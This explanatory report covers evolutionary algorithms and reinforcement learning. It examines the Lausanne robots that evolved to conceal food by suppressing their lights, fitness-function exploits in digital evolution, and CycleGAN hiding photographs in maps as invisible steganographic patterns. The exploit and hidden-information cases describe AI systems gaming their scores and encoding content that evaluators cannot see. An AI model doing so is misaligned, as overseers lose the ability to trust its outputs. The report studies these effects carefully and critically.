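# Unexpected strategies in evolved and learning agents: hidden signals and exploited physics

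## How evolution and learning produce behaviour that nobody wrote

Engineers use artificial evolution and machine learning to build systems without specifying their behaviour step by step. They write a score that measures success, and a program tries many versions of the system and keeps those that score well. The resulting behaviour is often not what the engineers had in mind. Small robots have evolved ways to hide from competitors that they have found food, an electronic circuit has come to depend on the physical quirks of one chip, and game-playing agents have scored points by exploiting errors in the simulator. The early cases date mostly from the 1990s, when researchers first evolved robots and circuits. Recent ones involve large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

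Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, trace the idea of evolving intelligent machines to Alan Turing, who suggested in the 1950s that such a machine would be too difficult for people to conceive directly, and that mutation and selective reproduction could produce one instead.

### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm is a search that scores a population of candidate designs, copies the best with random changes, and repeats. The formula that scores the candidates is the fitness function. OneMax, a toy problem that theorists use to study such algorithms, is small enough to work through by hand. Each candidate is a string of 0s and 1s, and its fitness is the number of 1s. Here is a population of four:

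| Candidate | String | Fitness | Chance of becoming a parent at each draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110100 | 3 | 30% |
| B | 011011 | 4 | 40% |
| C | 000101 | 2 | 20% |
| D | 010000 | 1 | 10% |

The last column follows from a common selection rule, the roulette wheel, which gives each candidate a chance of being selected in proportion to its fitness. Other rules need less information. *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* explains that tournament selection, for example, requires only a comparison between candidates.

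Suppose the wheel picks A and B. The algorithm recombines them by tossing a coin for each of the six positions to decide which parent supplies the digit. If the tosses come up A, B, A, B, B, B, the child is 110011, with a fitness of 4. Mutation then gives every digit a small chance of flipping, here one in six. If the third digit flips, the child becomes 111011 and scores 5, more than either parent. It replaces D, the weakest candidate, and the average fitness of the population rises from 2.5 to 3.5. That is one generation in the version that *Standard Steady State Genetic Algorithms Can Hillclimb Faster than Mutation-only Evolutionary Algorithms* (2017) analyses, which creates one new candidate per round. Many other versions replace the whole population at once. A random flip was more likely to lower the child's score than raise it, since four of its six digits were already 1. The population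 improves over many rounds because the algorithm discards the bad results.

Nobody can see the best solution for a robot in advance, as anyone can for OneMax. Floreano and Keller describe an experiment with a round, two-wheeled robot that had eight distance sensors, six on one side and two on the other. The genome was a string of bits that set the strength of the connections between the sensors and the wheels, and the fitness function rewarded efficient movement through a looping maze. The experimenters ran three separate populations of 80 genomes each. Within 100 generations, most of the robots drove without hitting the walls.

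The robots also evolved two behaviours that the fitness function did not specify. The wheels could turn either way and the score did not depend on direction, yet the best robots in every population drove with the six-sensor side in front. Robots that started out driving the other way ran into corners more often and so left fewer descendants. The best robots also settled at about half their top speed, and another 100 generations did not make them faster. When the experimenters forced the speed up, collisions increased, because the sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds and a fast robot detected the wall too late. Selection had produced a safe speed for that refresh rate without anyone calculating it.

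### One update of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. Murphy (2024) describes the standard setup in *Reinforcement Learning*. An agent receives observations from an environment and turns them into actions using a rule called its policy, which is usually a neural network. A reward function assigns a number to what happens. The aim is to find a policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

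The smallest example has nothing to observe and only two levers to pull. The program stores a preference for each lever, L for the left and R for the right, and converts the preferences into probabilities with a formula known as the softmax:

probability of left = exp(L) / (exp(L) + exp(R))

Both preferences start at 0, so each lever has a 50% chance. The program happens to pull the left one and receives a reward of 1. The update rule, which *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) gives in full, compares the reward with a baseline, often the average reward so far. It raises the preference for the chosen lever by

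step size × (1 − probability of that lever) × (reward − baseline)

and lowers the preference for the other lever by

step size × (probability of the other lever) × (reward − baseline).

With a step size of 0.4 and a baseline of 0, L rises to 0.2 and R falls to −0.2, so the chance of pulling the left lever next time is about 60%. If the reward had been below the baseline, the same update would have made the left lever less likely.

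Most tasks involve a long run of actions, and the reward may come well after the action that earned it. A basic algorithm for this situation, REINFORCE, lets the agent play through a whole episode and then applies the update

θ ← θ + η · Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ · Gₖ · ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, η is the step size, and π(aₖ | sₖ) is the probability the policy gave to action aₖ in situation sₖ. Gₖ is the total reward the agent collected from step k onwards, with later rewards reduced by a factor γ per step. The symbol ∇ marks the direction of change in θ that makes the action more probable. In Murphy's reading, a positive total of future reward makes the trajectory more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

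A single episode is weak evidence, since the agent may have been lucky. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes each update as based on a noisy sample, with progress coming from the average over many episodes. Averaging removes the effect of luck that does not recur, but not the effect of a fault in the environment that yields reward every time. This is because the update formula includes the amount of reward but not how the agent obtained it.

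### What the designer writes and what the search finds

An evolutionary algorithm can rank complete candidates by their final scores alone, while reinforcement learning usually adjusts one policy and assigns credit to its individual actions. The designer has much the same role in both, writing the score and setting up the conditions in which the search finds the behaviour. In the experiments of *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles*, robots had to visit a series of target points, and one measure of success served as both the fitness function for evolution between generations and the reward for learning within each robot's lifetime. The designer's role is also the same for the many neural networks that learn from a score on their output, such as the difference between the image they produce and the image they should have produced.

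Many of the surprises come from those conditions, which this report calls the medium. The medium is everything that physically or computationally carries an agent's behaviour, including the parts the designer ignored. For the maze robots, it included the shape of the corners, the uneven placing of the sensors and the 300-millisecond delay. For a simulated creature, it is the simulator, the program that computes an approximate version of a physical world, together with its rounding errors. A designer rarely writes all of the medium and may not know what is in it.

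### Cues and signals

When several agents share a medium, the behaviour of one can inform the others. Biologists distinguish cues from signals. A cue is a by-product of behaviour that informs others, although selection did not favour it for that reason. *The Indexical Voice* gives the example of a loud voice, which may imply health or physical strength. A signal is a behaviour or output that selection or training favoured because of how it affects a receiver. The usual definition in biology, by John Maynard Smith and David Harper, also requires the receiver's response to have evolved, as quoted in *Why language really is not a communication system* (Reboul, 2015). The looser definition suits artificial systems better, because the receiver is sometimes a fixed test program.

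*From Cues to Signals* (Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues, 2014) describes how a cue evolved into a signal in Avida, a software platform in which small self-copying programs compete for resources. The experiment had no explicit fitness function. A program reproduced once it had gathered ten units of food, and mutations came from copying errors. The researchers made half of the newborn prey poisonous, a quarter safe and a quarter potential mimics. Each prey displayed its class to the others, and at the start this display was only a cue.

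The experiment ran for about 4,200 generations, with 30 repeats at each strength of poison. When a poisonous meal reduced a predator's stored food by more than about a fifth, predators in nearly every run evolved to avoid poisonous prey. Mutation could give potential mimics an instruction that changed the class they displayed. Mimics came to use it in all populations, but with weak poison they showed no clear preference for any disguise. They mostly displayed themselves as poisonous only at the higher strengths, where predators were already avoiding the poisonous class. The researchers had supplied the instruction, but giving a false warning was useful because the predators had evolved that avoidance.

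Calling this deception is natural and harmless as long as the word describes an effect. An Avida program begins as a list of 100 instructions and has no intentions. The philosopher Ruth Millikan's account of function, which Reboul explains using the heart, fits such cases. The heart's function is to pump blood because that is why hearts have persisted, whatever anyone thinks about it. Similarly, calling a behaviour "hiding" means that it keeps information from a receiver, which does not require a plan or wish. Even "agent" is a loose term for some of the systems in this literature. A circuit that sorts two tones, or a network that turns one image into another, converts inputs into outputs and does not move about in a world or pursue anything there.

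### Exploits and surprises

An exploit is a strategy that scores well by using a property of the medium or the score that the designer did not mean it to use. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a clear example. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Clune were evolving neural networks that had to learn, during their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. The experimenters reshuffled the two categories every generation so that evolution could not build in the answer. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. The experimenters had presented food and poison in strict alternation, so a network could score well by doing the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. This strategy stopped working once the experimenters randomised the order.

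The maze robots also relied on facts that their designers had not considered, but their half-speed driving is not an exploit because the designers wanted them to drive without crashing, and they did. Whether a behaviour counts as an exploit depends on the designers' intentions, and neither the robots nor the networks had access to those.

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as "observing an outcome that significantly differs from expectations", whether those expectations came from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. An algorithm can surprise the person who wrote it, even though it is a list of unambiguous instructions. They explain this with a well-known result in theoretical computer science that, for many programs, the only way to learn the outcome is to run them.

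On this definition, surprise depends on the experimenter, so two people may look at the same result and disagree about whether it was surprising. Hindsight bias makes the disagreement worse, because people tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know that it happened. A reader who has just learned about the alternating food and poison may feel that the flaw was obvious. Lehman and colleagues ask such readers to give the original experimenters some leeway. The request is fair, but if only the experimenters can report on their own surprise, their reports are poor evidence that nobody could have predicted the result.

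"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" collects 32 anecdotes and sorts them into four categories. The organisers picked them from 90 submissions as a set of "greatest hits", so the collection cannot show how common such results are.

A fitness function is misspecified when it scores something other than what the experimenter intended. An evolved lens system met every formal requirement and beat earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

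In unintended debugging, evolution reveals a fault in software or hardware. In one case, evolution took five times as long as before to produce a simulated robot arm that could reach its targets. The researchers found that a change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The arm still reached its targets by slowly turning its elbow away and then whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round.

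In the third category, exceeded expectations, the solution is legitimate and better than the experimenter thought possible. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, to see whether evolution would find the textbook method, in which each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. Many robots spun their way to the light instead. The textbook method needs finely balanced settings, whereas a very large share of the possible genomes produce spinning, so a random search is far more likely to find spinning. Spinning also worked better at high speed and got robots stuck in corners less often.

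The remaining category is convergence with biology, in which results resemble something in nature. Tom Ray's Tierra, a 1990 system of self-copying programs, produced parasites that ran their neighbours' copying code instead of their own.

These categories overlap. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy model had failed to rule out. Lehman and colleagues class this as misspecified fitness, though it could equally count as a bug in the model. They class the robots that concealed food, like the spinning ones, under exceeded expectations, even though the experimenters had expected the food-concealing robots to deal with competition simply by leaving their lights off.

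## Robots that evolved to hide where the food was

The robots that hid where the food was evolved in experiments in Lausanne, Switzerland, by the engineers Sara Mitri and Dario Floreano, the biologist Laurent Keller and their colleagues. They wanted to watch communication evolve, which is difficult with animals because signals leave no fossils and the most social species breed slowly in the laboratory. *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) compared conditions that favour cooperation with conditions that favour competition. *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) then followed the competitive case generation by generation.

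Competing robots evolved to keep their lights off near food most of the time, but they never stopped using them there completely. A more striking story also circulates, in which some of the robots drove behind the food to block their own light, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

### The arena and the robots

Each trial began with ten robots at random positions in a square arena, three metres on a side. Two objects stood near opposite corners, one representing food and the other poison. Both gave off red light that a robot could see from anywhere in the arena, so the light did not show which was which. The food stood on a disc of grey paper and the poison on a disc of black paper. To tell the objects apart, a robot had to drive onto a disc and detect the shade with a sensor on its underside.

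A trial lasted one minute, divided into 1,200 steps of 50 milliseconds. A robot gained a point for every step on the food paper and lost a point for every step on the poison paper. The fitness function included only these points. Each robot also had a ring around its body that could light up blue and a camera with an all-round view that could detect other robots' blue light. Lighting up did not directly affect a robot's score.

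A robot that attracted others to the food could still lose its own place there, because at most eight of the ten robots could fit around the food at once, and those there sometimes pushed each other away.

A small neural network controlled each robot. Two of its inputs registered contact with the food or the poison paper and then faded over the following steps, which gave the robot a brief memory. Eight more inputs measured the red and the blue light in each quarter of the camera's view. Every input connected directly to three outputs. Two outputs set the speed and direction of the robot's tracks, and the third switched the blue light on whenever its value rose above zero. The network had 30 connections, and the genome stored the strength of each in eight bits. The 2009 experiments used 33 connections because they included an eleventh input, with a constant value, that let a robot act even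 when it sensed nothing.

The population consisted of 100 groups of ten robots. The genomes were random at the start, so the first robots had no useful behaviour. After each generation the program selected the best fifth of the population, recombined and mutated their genomes, and formed new groups. This continued for 500 generations, and the researchers repeated every experiment 20 times with new random genomes. The robots evolved in a simulator that modelled the mechanics of real robots. At the end of the 2007 experiments, the researchers loaded evolved genomes into the real machines, which behaved as the simulated robots had.

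### Four combinations of kinship and selection

Evolutionary theory predicts that help that reduces the helper's own reproductive success should evolve mainly among relatives, or where whole groups compete with each other. Floreano and colleagues varied both factors. Each group contained either ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and they selected either the 200 best individuals or all the members of the 20 best groups. For each of the four combinations, they also ran a control experiment with the blue lights disabled to measure how well robots could do without communicating.

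| Group members | Selection picked | Where robots mostly lit up | Performance compared with disabled lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best groups | Near food in 12 lines, near poison in 8 | Higher |
| Clones | Best individuals | Near food or near poison, depending on the line | Higher |
| Unrelated robots | Best groups | Near food or near poison, depending on the line | Higher |
| Unrelated robots | Best individuals | Away from food | Lower |

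Clones under group selection evolved two working systems of communication. In 12 of the 20 independent repeats, the robots lit up blue near the food, and blue light attracted them. In the other eight they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those eight, blue light repelled them. Signalling food worked better, with an average score of 259.6 against 197.0 for signalling poison. *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, Mitri's 2009 doctoral thesis, gives these scores as 0.43 and 0.33, on a scale where 1 would mean spending every step of the trial at the food. Floreano and colleagues suggest that food signalling had the advantage because a robot can keep signalling for as long as it feeds. The blue light also remains visible when a crowd of feeding robots blocks the red light of the food.

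The eight lines with the poorer system did not change to the better one in the last 200 generations. Switching would have required the signal and the response to change together, because either change alone lowers performance and selection removes it. If a robot starts to light up near food while its companions still avoid blue light, it drives them away from the food. If it starts to approach blue light while the others still use it to mark poison, it ends up at the poison. Four lines did switch to signalling food under the two mixed conditions, where the poison signal was weak. Poison-signalling robots in those conditions lit up during only 18.3% and 24.0% of their time at the poison, compared with 82.3% among clones under group selection.

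Having a light made the robots worse at foraging only in the remaining combination, in which the robots were unrelated and selected individually. According to the figures in Mitri's thesis, they performed 4.7% worse than robots with disabled lights, whereas lights improved performance by 7.1% to 16.7% under the other three conditions. In all 20 lines, these robots tended to light up when they were far from the food, yet in 17 of the lines blue light still attracted them.

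This pair of habits is strange, since robots that mostly light up away from food seem to be poor guides to it. Floreano and colleagues proposed a historical explanation. Early in evolution the robots flashed at random, and because they gathered at the food, most of the blue light came from there. Selection therefore favoured robots that approached blue light. Once that response was common, lighting up elsewhere could evolve as "a deceptive strategy for decreasing competition near the food". The 2007 paper mentions a further experiment in support of the first step but does not show its data, and the test came in the 2009 paper.

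### How a random light became informative

Mitri and colleagues kept the competitive conditions, with unrelated robots and individual selection, and first took the lights out of the robots' control. At every step, each robot's light came on with a probability of one half, wherever the robot was. The robots could still evolve how they drove and how they responded to light.

The light nevertheless became a cue to where the food was. As the robots evolved to find the food and stay there, more of them stood near it, which made the blue light there stronger. From the third generation onwards, the light was significantly stronger near the food than in the rest of the arena. After generation 9, the robots were significantly attracted to the light.

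The designers had given the robots lights and cameras, but they had not designed this connection between a robot's position and what its light revealed. In her thesis, Mitri writes that the team included many features of the simulation to model the physical robots precisely, not because anyone expected them to affect communication. A more abstract model, in which agents exchange signals without occupying space, would have had no crowd at the food, and so would have lacked the cue that existed here before any signal had evolved.

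To measure how much the light revealed, the researchers used what each robot's camera saw before the robot reached the food. At every step they ranked the four quarters of the view from the one with the most blue light to the one with the least, and noted which quarter contained the food. This gave four proportions, p₁ to p₄, where p₁ is the share of steps in which the food lay in the brightest quarter. They then calculated the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

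H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃ + p₄ log p₄)

If the light reveals nothing, the food is equally likely to lie in any of the four quarters, and H takes its maximum value of log 4, or about 1.39. The information index is the fraction of that uncertainty which the light removes:

I = (1.39 − H) / 1.39

The index runs from 0, when the light is useless, to 1, when the food always lies in a quarter of the same brightness rank. If the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16%, the index would be only 0.12, but a robot heading for the brightest quarter would be right about twice as often as one choosing at random.

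### How the robots came to conceal the food

In the main experiment, the genome also controlled the light. For the first three generations, the robots lit up about half the time in every part of the arena, because their genomes were still close to random. The information index rose as the robots became better at finding food, and it peaked at 0.12 in generation 16.

By then, robots that lit up near the food were drawing competitors to it. Robots whose genomes kept the light off there fed with less disturbance and left more descendants. The index fell steeply between generations 16 and 46, and from generation 23 onwards it was significantly lower than in the experiment with random light. After generation 52, the robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison. In all but one of the remaining generations, they were also less likely to light up near the food than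 in the open arena.

The robots' attraction to light changed more slowly than the information the light carried. The researchers measured attraction by placing a robot at a set distance from a stationary robot with its light on and recording whether the first robot had moved closer or further away after ten steps. A score of 1 meant that it always approached, and −1 that it always retreated. Floreano and colleagues had used a similar test in 2007, with four trials for each robot. Attraction rose until generation 36, some 20 generations after the information had peaked, and then declined until about generation 200. It averaged 0.06 from generation 36 to the end. In the experiment with random light, where robots could not conceal anything, attraction kept increasing and averaged 0.2.

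Both experiments used the same arena, the same number of robots and the same competition for space, and differed only in whether the genome could control the light. The comparison is therefore good evidence that selection on lighting caused the loss of information. It also confirms the first step of the 2007 explanation, that robots can evolve an attraction to blue light even if none has ever used it to signal.

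### Why the concealment stayed incomplete

The information index levelled off above zero after about 50 to 100 generations, and blue light still slightly attracted the robots in generation 500. Mitri points out that calculating the signaller's best strategy would have predicted no signalling at all, since a competing robot gains nothing by advertising its food.

According to Mitri and colleagues, concealment weakens the selection that produced it. A robot that lights up near food loses more when the light attracts more competitors. While the light is informative, selection favours robots that approach it, so lights near food draw crowds and selection acts strongly against them. As more robots go dark near food, following blue light becomes less useful, and attraction to it declines. A robot that lights up near food then attracts few others and loses little, so selection barely acts against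 it, and mutation keeps producing more robots like it. If such robots become common enough to make the light informative again, attraction recovers and so does the pressure to go dark. The population settles where these effects balance.

To look for this mechanism in their data, the researchers estimated the selection pressure against lighting up near food in each generation, using the correlation between how often robots did so and how well they performed. As expected, this pressure was greater when the robots were more attracted to blue light. The relationship was weak, with an average correlation of 0.13, so most of the variation in selection pressure remained unexplained. It was statistically significant in only 11 of the 20 lines.

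The final robots also varied widely, as one would expect under weak selection. Mitri and colleagues examined all 200,000 robots from the last ten generations of the 20 lines. Of these, 61.5% never lit up near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third of the robots moved away from blue light, and another third were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot. An observer who watched a few robots from one group could easily have misjudged what the population had evolved to do.

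To test the role of mutation, the researchers cut the rates of mutation and recombination to a hundredth of their usual values from generation 250 onwards. They waited until then because populations with so little mutation lacked the diversity to evolve good foraging. The average frequency of lighting up near food fell by a third, from 0.12 to 0.08, but neither the amount of information nor the attraction to blue light changed significantly. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots had become better foragers. More of them stood at the food, which made up for each one lighting up less often.

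This result complicates the idea that mutation maintains the robots that light up near food. If fresh mutations were the only source of such robots, a hundredfold reduction in the mutation rate should eventually have removed nearly all of them. A fall of only a third in 250 generations suggests that selection against the existing ones was very weak, which agrees with the rest of the explanation. The spread between lines also grew, to a standard deviation of 0.24 around the average of 0.08. A few lines whose robots often lit up near food, among many whose robots rarely did, would produce these figures.

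Real animals face a further limit, which Mitri and colleagues illustrate with a small rodent crossing a forest floor at night. Its rustling reveals its position to an owl. Selection can favour quieter movement and quieter ground, but the rodent cannot move silently. The robots could switch off their lights without penalty, yet their concealment was still incomplete.

### Concealment and deception

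Newspapers and magazines described the result more simply, as deception. The science journalist Ed Yong (2009) did so in *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, though he described the experiment accurately, including the incomplete suppression. The 2007 paper had used the same word. In her thesis, which appeared two months after Yong's article, Mitri removed the word from her account of the 2007 result. She wrote of the later analysis that the "robots did not evolve to deceive each other" but were concealing information.

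Mitri's glossary distinguishes deceptive signals from unreliable ones. A deceptive signal evolves because it leaves receivers worse off than others who receive no signal, while an unreliable signal evolves because it leaves receivers worse off than they would be with the original cue. A robot that goes dark at the food removes the help its random flashing would have given, but doesn't send other robots to the wrong place by doing so. To be deceptive by this definition, the lights in the rest of the arena would have to have evolved because they led robots astray.

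The robots' continuing attraction to blue light is evidence against this. If following the light had usually led away from the food, selection should have produced robots that avoided the light. Instead, robots with a slight attraction to it (0.09) had the best average performance in the last ten generations. The information index cannot show whether the light usually led toward the food or away from it, because the index would also be high if the food always lay in the darkest quarter of the view.

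Unrelated robots with lights, however, performed 4.7% worse than those without them, as one would expect if the lights misled the robots. Mitri recognises this problem and traces it to a small minority. About 97.7% of the robots had responses to blue light within a broad middle range, and their performance did not differ significantly from the best average of 0.29. The other 2.3% were strongly attracted or repelled, and they averaged only 0.01.

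The minority is probably too small to account for the whole loss. If 2.3% of the robots score close to zero and everyone else scores 0.29, the average falls by only about 2%. The comparison is rough, because the 4.7% figure comes from the last 50 generations and the analysis of responses from the last ten. Differences within the middle range that were too small to be statistically significant could make up the rest. The data do not rule out that the lights did some harm to ordinary robots. "Concealment" is the better description of what the experiments established, though some misdirection may also have occurred.

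### The robots behind the food source

Lehman and colleagues give a different account in their collection of anecdotes, citing a personal communication. They report that some competing robots still lit up after finding food, but then drove behind the food source, which hid their light from the others. The experimenters had expected the robots to leave their lights off.

Neither the 2007 paper nor the 2009 paper describes such behaviour, and neither does Mitri's thesis, which covers the experiments at much greater length. The thesis comes closest when it remarks that feeding robots block the food's red light from view. This shows that objects in the simulated arena could hide a light, but those robots are in front of the food, not behind it.

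The layout of the arena makes the story plausible. The food source was 20 centimetres across and each robot about 12. The paper disc extended 15 centimetres beyond the food source, so a robot could collect full points from any position around it. The food source stood a metre from a corner, so a robot on the corner side would have had it between itself and much of the arena.

However, the published measurements could not have revealed the trick. They treated the whole paper disc as one area, so a robot that shone from behind the food would count as one that lit up near food. The information index was based on what other robots' cameras received, so it could have reflected the missing light but not the reason for it.

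The anecdote also says the robots hid "rather than modifying how they signaled", but in the 2009 experiment they did modify how they signalled, which explains the loss of information without any robots driving behind the food. Both accounts could be true, since the anecdote concerns only some of the robots and the population was so varied. But the evidence that robots suppressed their light comes from 20 lines, a control experiment and 500 generations of measurements. Nobody has said in print how many robots drove behind the food, in how many lines, or whether selection favoured them for doing so, so a few might have parked there by chance.

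### Kinship as a matter of degree

The 2007 experiments compared groups of clones with groups of strangers. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, tested intermediate levels of relatedness. They used groups of eight robots, with room for six at the food, and always selected individuals. They defined relatedness as the probability that a robot receiving a signal is a clone of the sender. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, for example, the sender is one of the clones seven times out of eight, and six of its seven companions are then clones too, so the group's relatedness is 7/8 × 6/7 = 0.75.

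The researchers evolved 30 populations at each of five levels of relatedness, from 0 to 1. They measured the light's reliability the way the 2009 paper measured information, but excluded moments when a robot could see no blue light. Reliability rose with relatedness (correlation 0.58). Performance also rose with relatedness up to 0.75, but was no higher at 1.

Kin selection explains the pattern. A robot that lights up at the food loses some feeding time to the robots it attracts. If those robots are its clones, their gains help spread the genome that produced the signal, but if they are unrelated, their gains help spread competing genomes.

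To check that communication was responsible, the researchers repeated the experiment with robots that could not see blue light. Performance then no longer depended significantly on relatedness. Unrelated robots that could see blue light had less reliable signals than the blind ones and foraged less well. In the blind populations, the light could not influence other robots, so selection did not favor suppressing it, and it continued to reveal the food as a by-product. This repeated the suppression found in 2009, in new populations and with smaller groups, but it was not an independent replication because the same team used the same kind of simulated robot.

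The total amount of light did not change significantly with relatedness, but related robots lit up more often near the food and less often elsewhere. Biologists often use the frequency of animals' signals as a stand-in for their honesty, which would have failed here. Populations that signalled more performed worse when the robots were unrelated and better when they were clones. Only measuring what a robot could learn from the light it saw separated honest populations from secretive ones. When Mitri and colleagues deducted a little from a robot's score for every step it spent lit, frequency became a better guide in some conditions but was still misleading in groups with little or no relatedness.

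### Chance and the choice of signal

Twelve lines of clones marked the food in 2007 and eight marked the poison. They all evolved under the same rules, so kinship does not explain the difference. Wischmann, Floreano and Keller studied this kind of divergence in *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations of simulated robots*. Their robots lived in groups of 20 clones, in an arena with food but no poison. The robots could detect the food only when they were on top of it, and could produce blue and green light. The researchers evolved 20 populations for 1,000 generations, starting from random genomes.

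In all 20 populations, the robots evolved to show one of the colours while they were on the food. In 11 populations, they used no other signal. In the other nine, they also showed the second colour while searching, so it indicated an absence of food. Robots with one signal were more efficient, spending an average of 19.6% of their time on the food, compared with 16.8% for robots with two.

The one-signal and two-signal populations diverged within the first ten generations. In the one-signal populations, light on the food quickly became more common than the searching colour, which robots showed in the open arena, and the searching colour then almost disappeared. In the two-signal populations, the searching colour spread faster, and the robots came to depend on it. Wischmann and colleagues demonstrated this by blocking the searching colour in every generation of every population. This lowered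 performance in the two-signal populations in all generations after the first, but never had a significant effect in the one-signal populations. Chance differences in early mutations, and in how they spread, had determined which signals were useful later.

The researchers then put ten robots from one population and ten from another in the same arena. None had evolved under such competition. The performance of the one-signal robots fell by 43.6%, to 0.111, while that of the two-signal robots fell by only 16.1%, to 0.14. The two-signal robots had been less efficient before the mixing but now performed better. Anyone who had chosen a population by its score at the end of evolution would probably have picked one with a single signal, even though that type did worse in mixed groups.

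## Networks that learned to hide information in images and messages

The robots in Lausanne could hide only the position of the food, which they did by leaving a light off. Neural networks that produce images or messages can hide much more. In 2017, researchers discovered that CycleGAN, a system that can turn aerial photographs into maps, stored details of each photograph in the map as a pattern too faint to see. Its training rewarded maps from which another network could rebuild the photograph, but did not call for hiding anything. In other experiments, researchers directly rewarded agents for keeping a message from an eavesdropper, and the agents' methods were unexpected. A third group of researchers rewarded simulated pursuers only for catching their target, and found that each pursuer learned to respond to the others' movements.

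### Two translators and two discriminators

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which converts one kind of image into another without matched examples. Nobody has a colour photograph of the riverbank that Monet painted in 1873, for instance, but CycleGAN needs only a collection of Monet paintings and a collection of landscape photographs.

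The system consists of four neural networks, two translators and two discriminators. The translator F turns a photograph x into a map F(x), and the translator G turns a map y into a photograph G(y). Each translator is paired with a discriminator, which learns to distinguish real images from generated ones. Training adjusts each translator until the maps or photographs it generates pass as real.

A discriminator checks only whether an image looks like a map, and not whether it is a map of the right place. F could satisfy it by turning every photograph of Paris into a convincing map of Lyon. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a second requirement, based on the idea that a sentence translated from English into French and back again should come out unchanged. They expressed it as a loss, a score that training tries to make as small as possible:

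L_cyc = average of ‖G(F(x)) − x‖₁ over the photographs + average of ‖F(G(y)) − y‖₁ over the maps

The symbol ‖·‖₁ stands for the sum of the absolute differences between two images, pixel by pixel. This cyclic consistency loss is zero only if every photograph survives the trip to a map and back, and every map survives the trip to a photograph and back. The full objective combines it with one term for each discriminator:

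L = L_GAN(F) + L_GAN(G) + 10 × L_cyc

Each L_GAN term measures how well a discriminator distinguishes a translator's images from real ones. Training adjusts the translators to lower these terms and the discriminators to raise them.

Zhu and colleagues noted that CycleGAN amounts to two autoencoders, networks that convert an image into an internal code and then rebuild the image from it. In CycleGAN, the code must also look like a picture of the other kind. The researchers came close to describing the problem that emerged later, since training an autoencoder pushes as much useful information as possible into the code.

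### Why the map has to carry more than it shows

The original design assumed that both translators would be bijections, with each photograph matching exactly one map and each map exactly one photograph. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, pointed out that no such correspondence exists. A single map fits a vast number of photographs, which may differ in the colour of the roofs or the position of the trees.

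A short calculation shows what the loss does in this situation. Suppose that two photographs, x₁ and x₂, show the same streets but with different roofs, and that F draws exactly the same map y for both. G can produce only one photograph from y, so it cannot match both originals. Whatever it produces,

‖G(y) − x₁‖₁ + ‖G(y) − x₂‖₁ ≥ ‖x₁ − x₂‖₁

If F draws the same map for two photographs, the combined error is at least the difference between the photographs, however good G becomes. F can reduce the error below that limit only by drawing two different maps. The difference between the maps can be too small for the discriminator to penalise, as long as G responds to it.

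Digital images can hold many such differences. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, one of the sizes that Zhu and colleagues used, contains 196,608 numbers, each of which can take 256 levels. Raising some of these numbers by one level and leaving the others alone could encode 196,608 bits (24 kilobytes, roughly the size of a small compressed photograph) in a map that would look the same to a person.

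The loss therefore rewards F for putting the whole photograph into the map, while the discriminator rewards it for producing something that looks like an ordinary map. F can do both by encoding the photograph in a faint pattern. This is steganography, the hiding of information inside something that looks ordinary, although no part of the objective refers to it. The training also didn't require the pattern to be invisible to people, since only another network evaluated the map's appearance.

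### The evidence for a hidden pattern

Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, for 500 passes through the data. In one example, they then gave it a photograph that was not in the training data and showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the same area as solid grey, yet when CycleGAN turned this map back into a photograph, the dots reappeared in the right places. The researchers saw the same effect with nearly every aerial photograph, and also after training on other kinds of images.

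The original paper already contained a sign of this. Zhu and colleagues noted that the reconstructed images closely matched the inputs, and their examples included aerial photographs rebuilt from maps. They presented the match as the intended effect of the loss. That may well be right for horses and zebras, but an ordinary map does not contain enough information to rebuild a photograph so closely.

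To look for the missing information, Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast in the maps. Areas that had looked blank in a generated map turned out to contain a fine texture, which was absent from a real map after the same treatment. They then added random noise z to the generated maps and measured how much the reconstructed photograph changed:

V = average of ‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖₁

Averaged over 50 photographs, the change was already close to its maximum when the noise had a standard deviation of about three brightness levels out of 256. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail to save space, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, in which neighbouring pixels changed together, had much less effect. Most of the information about the photograph therefore lay in rapid, low-contrast variation between nearby pixels rather than in the visible streets and parks.

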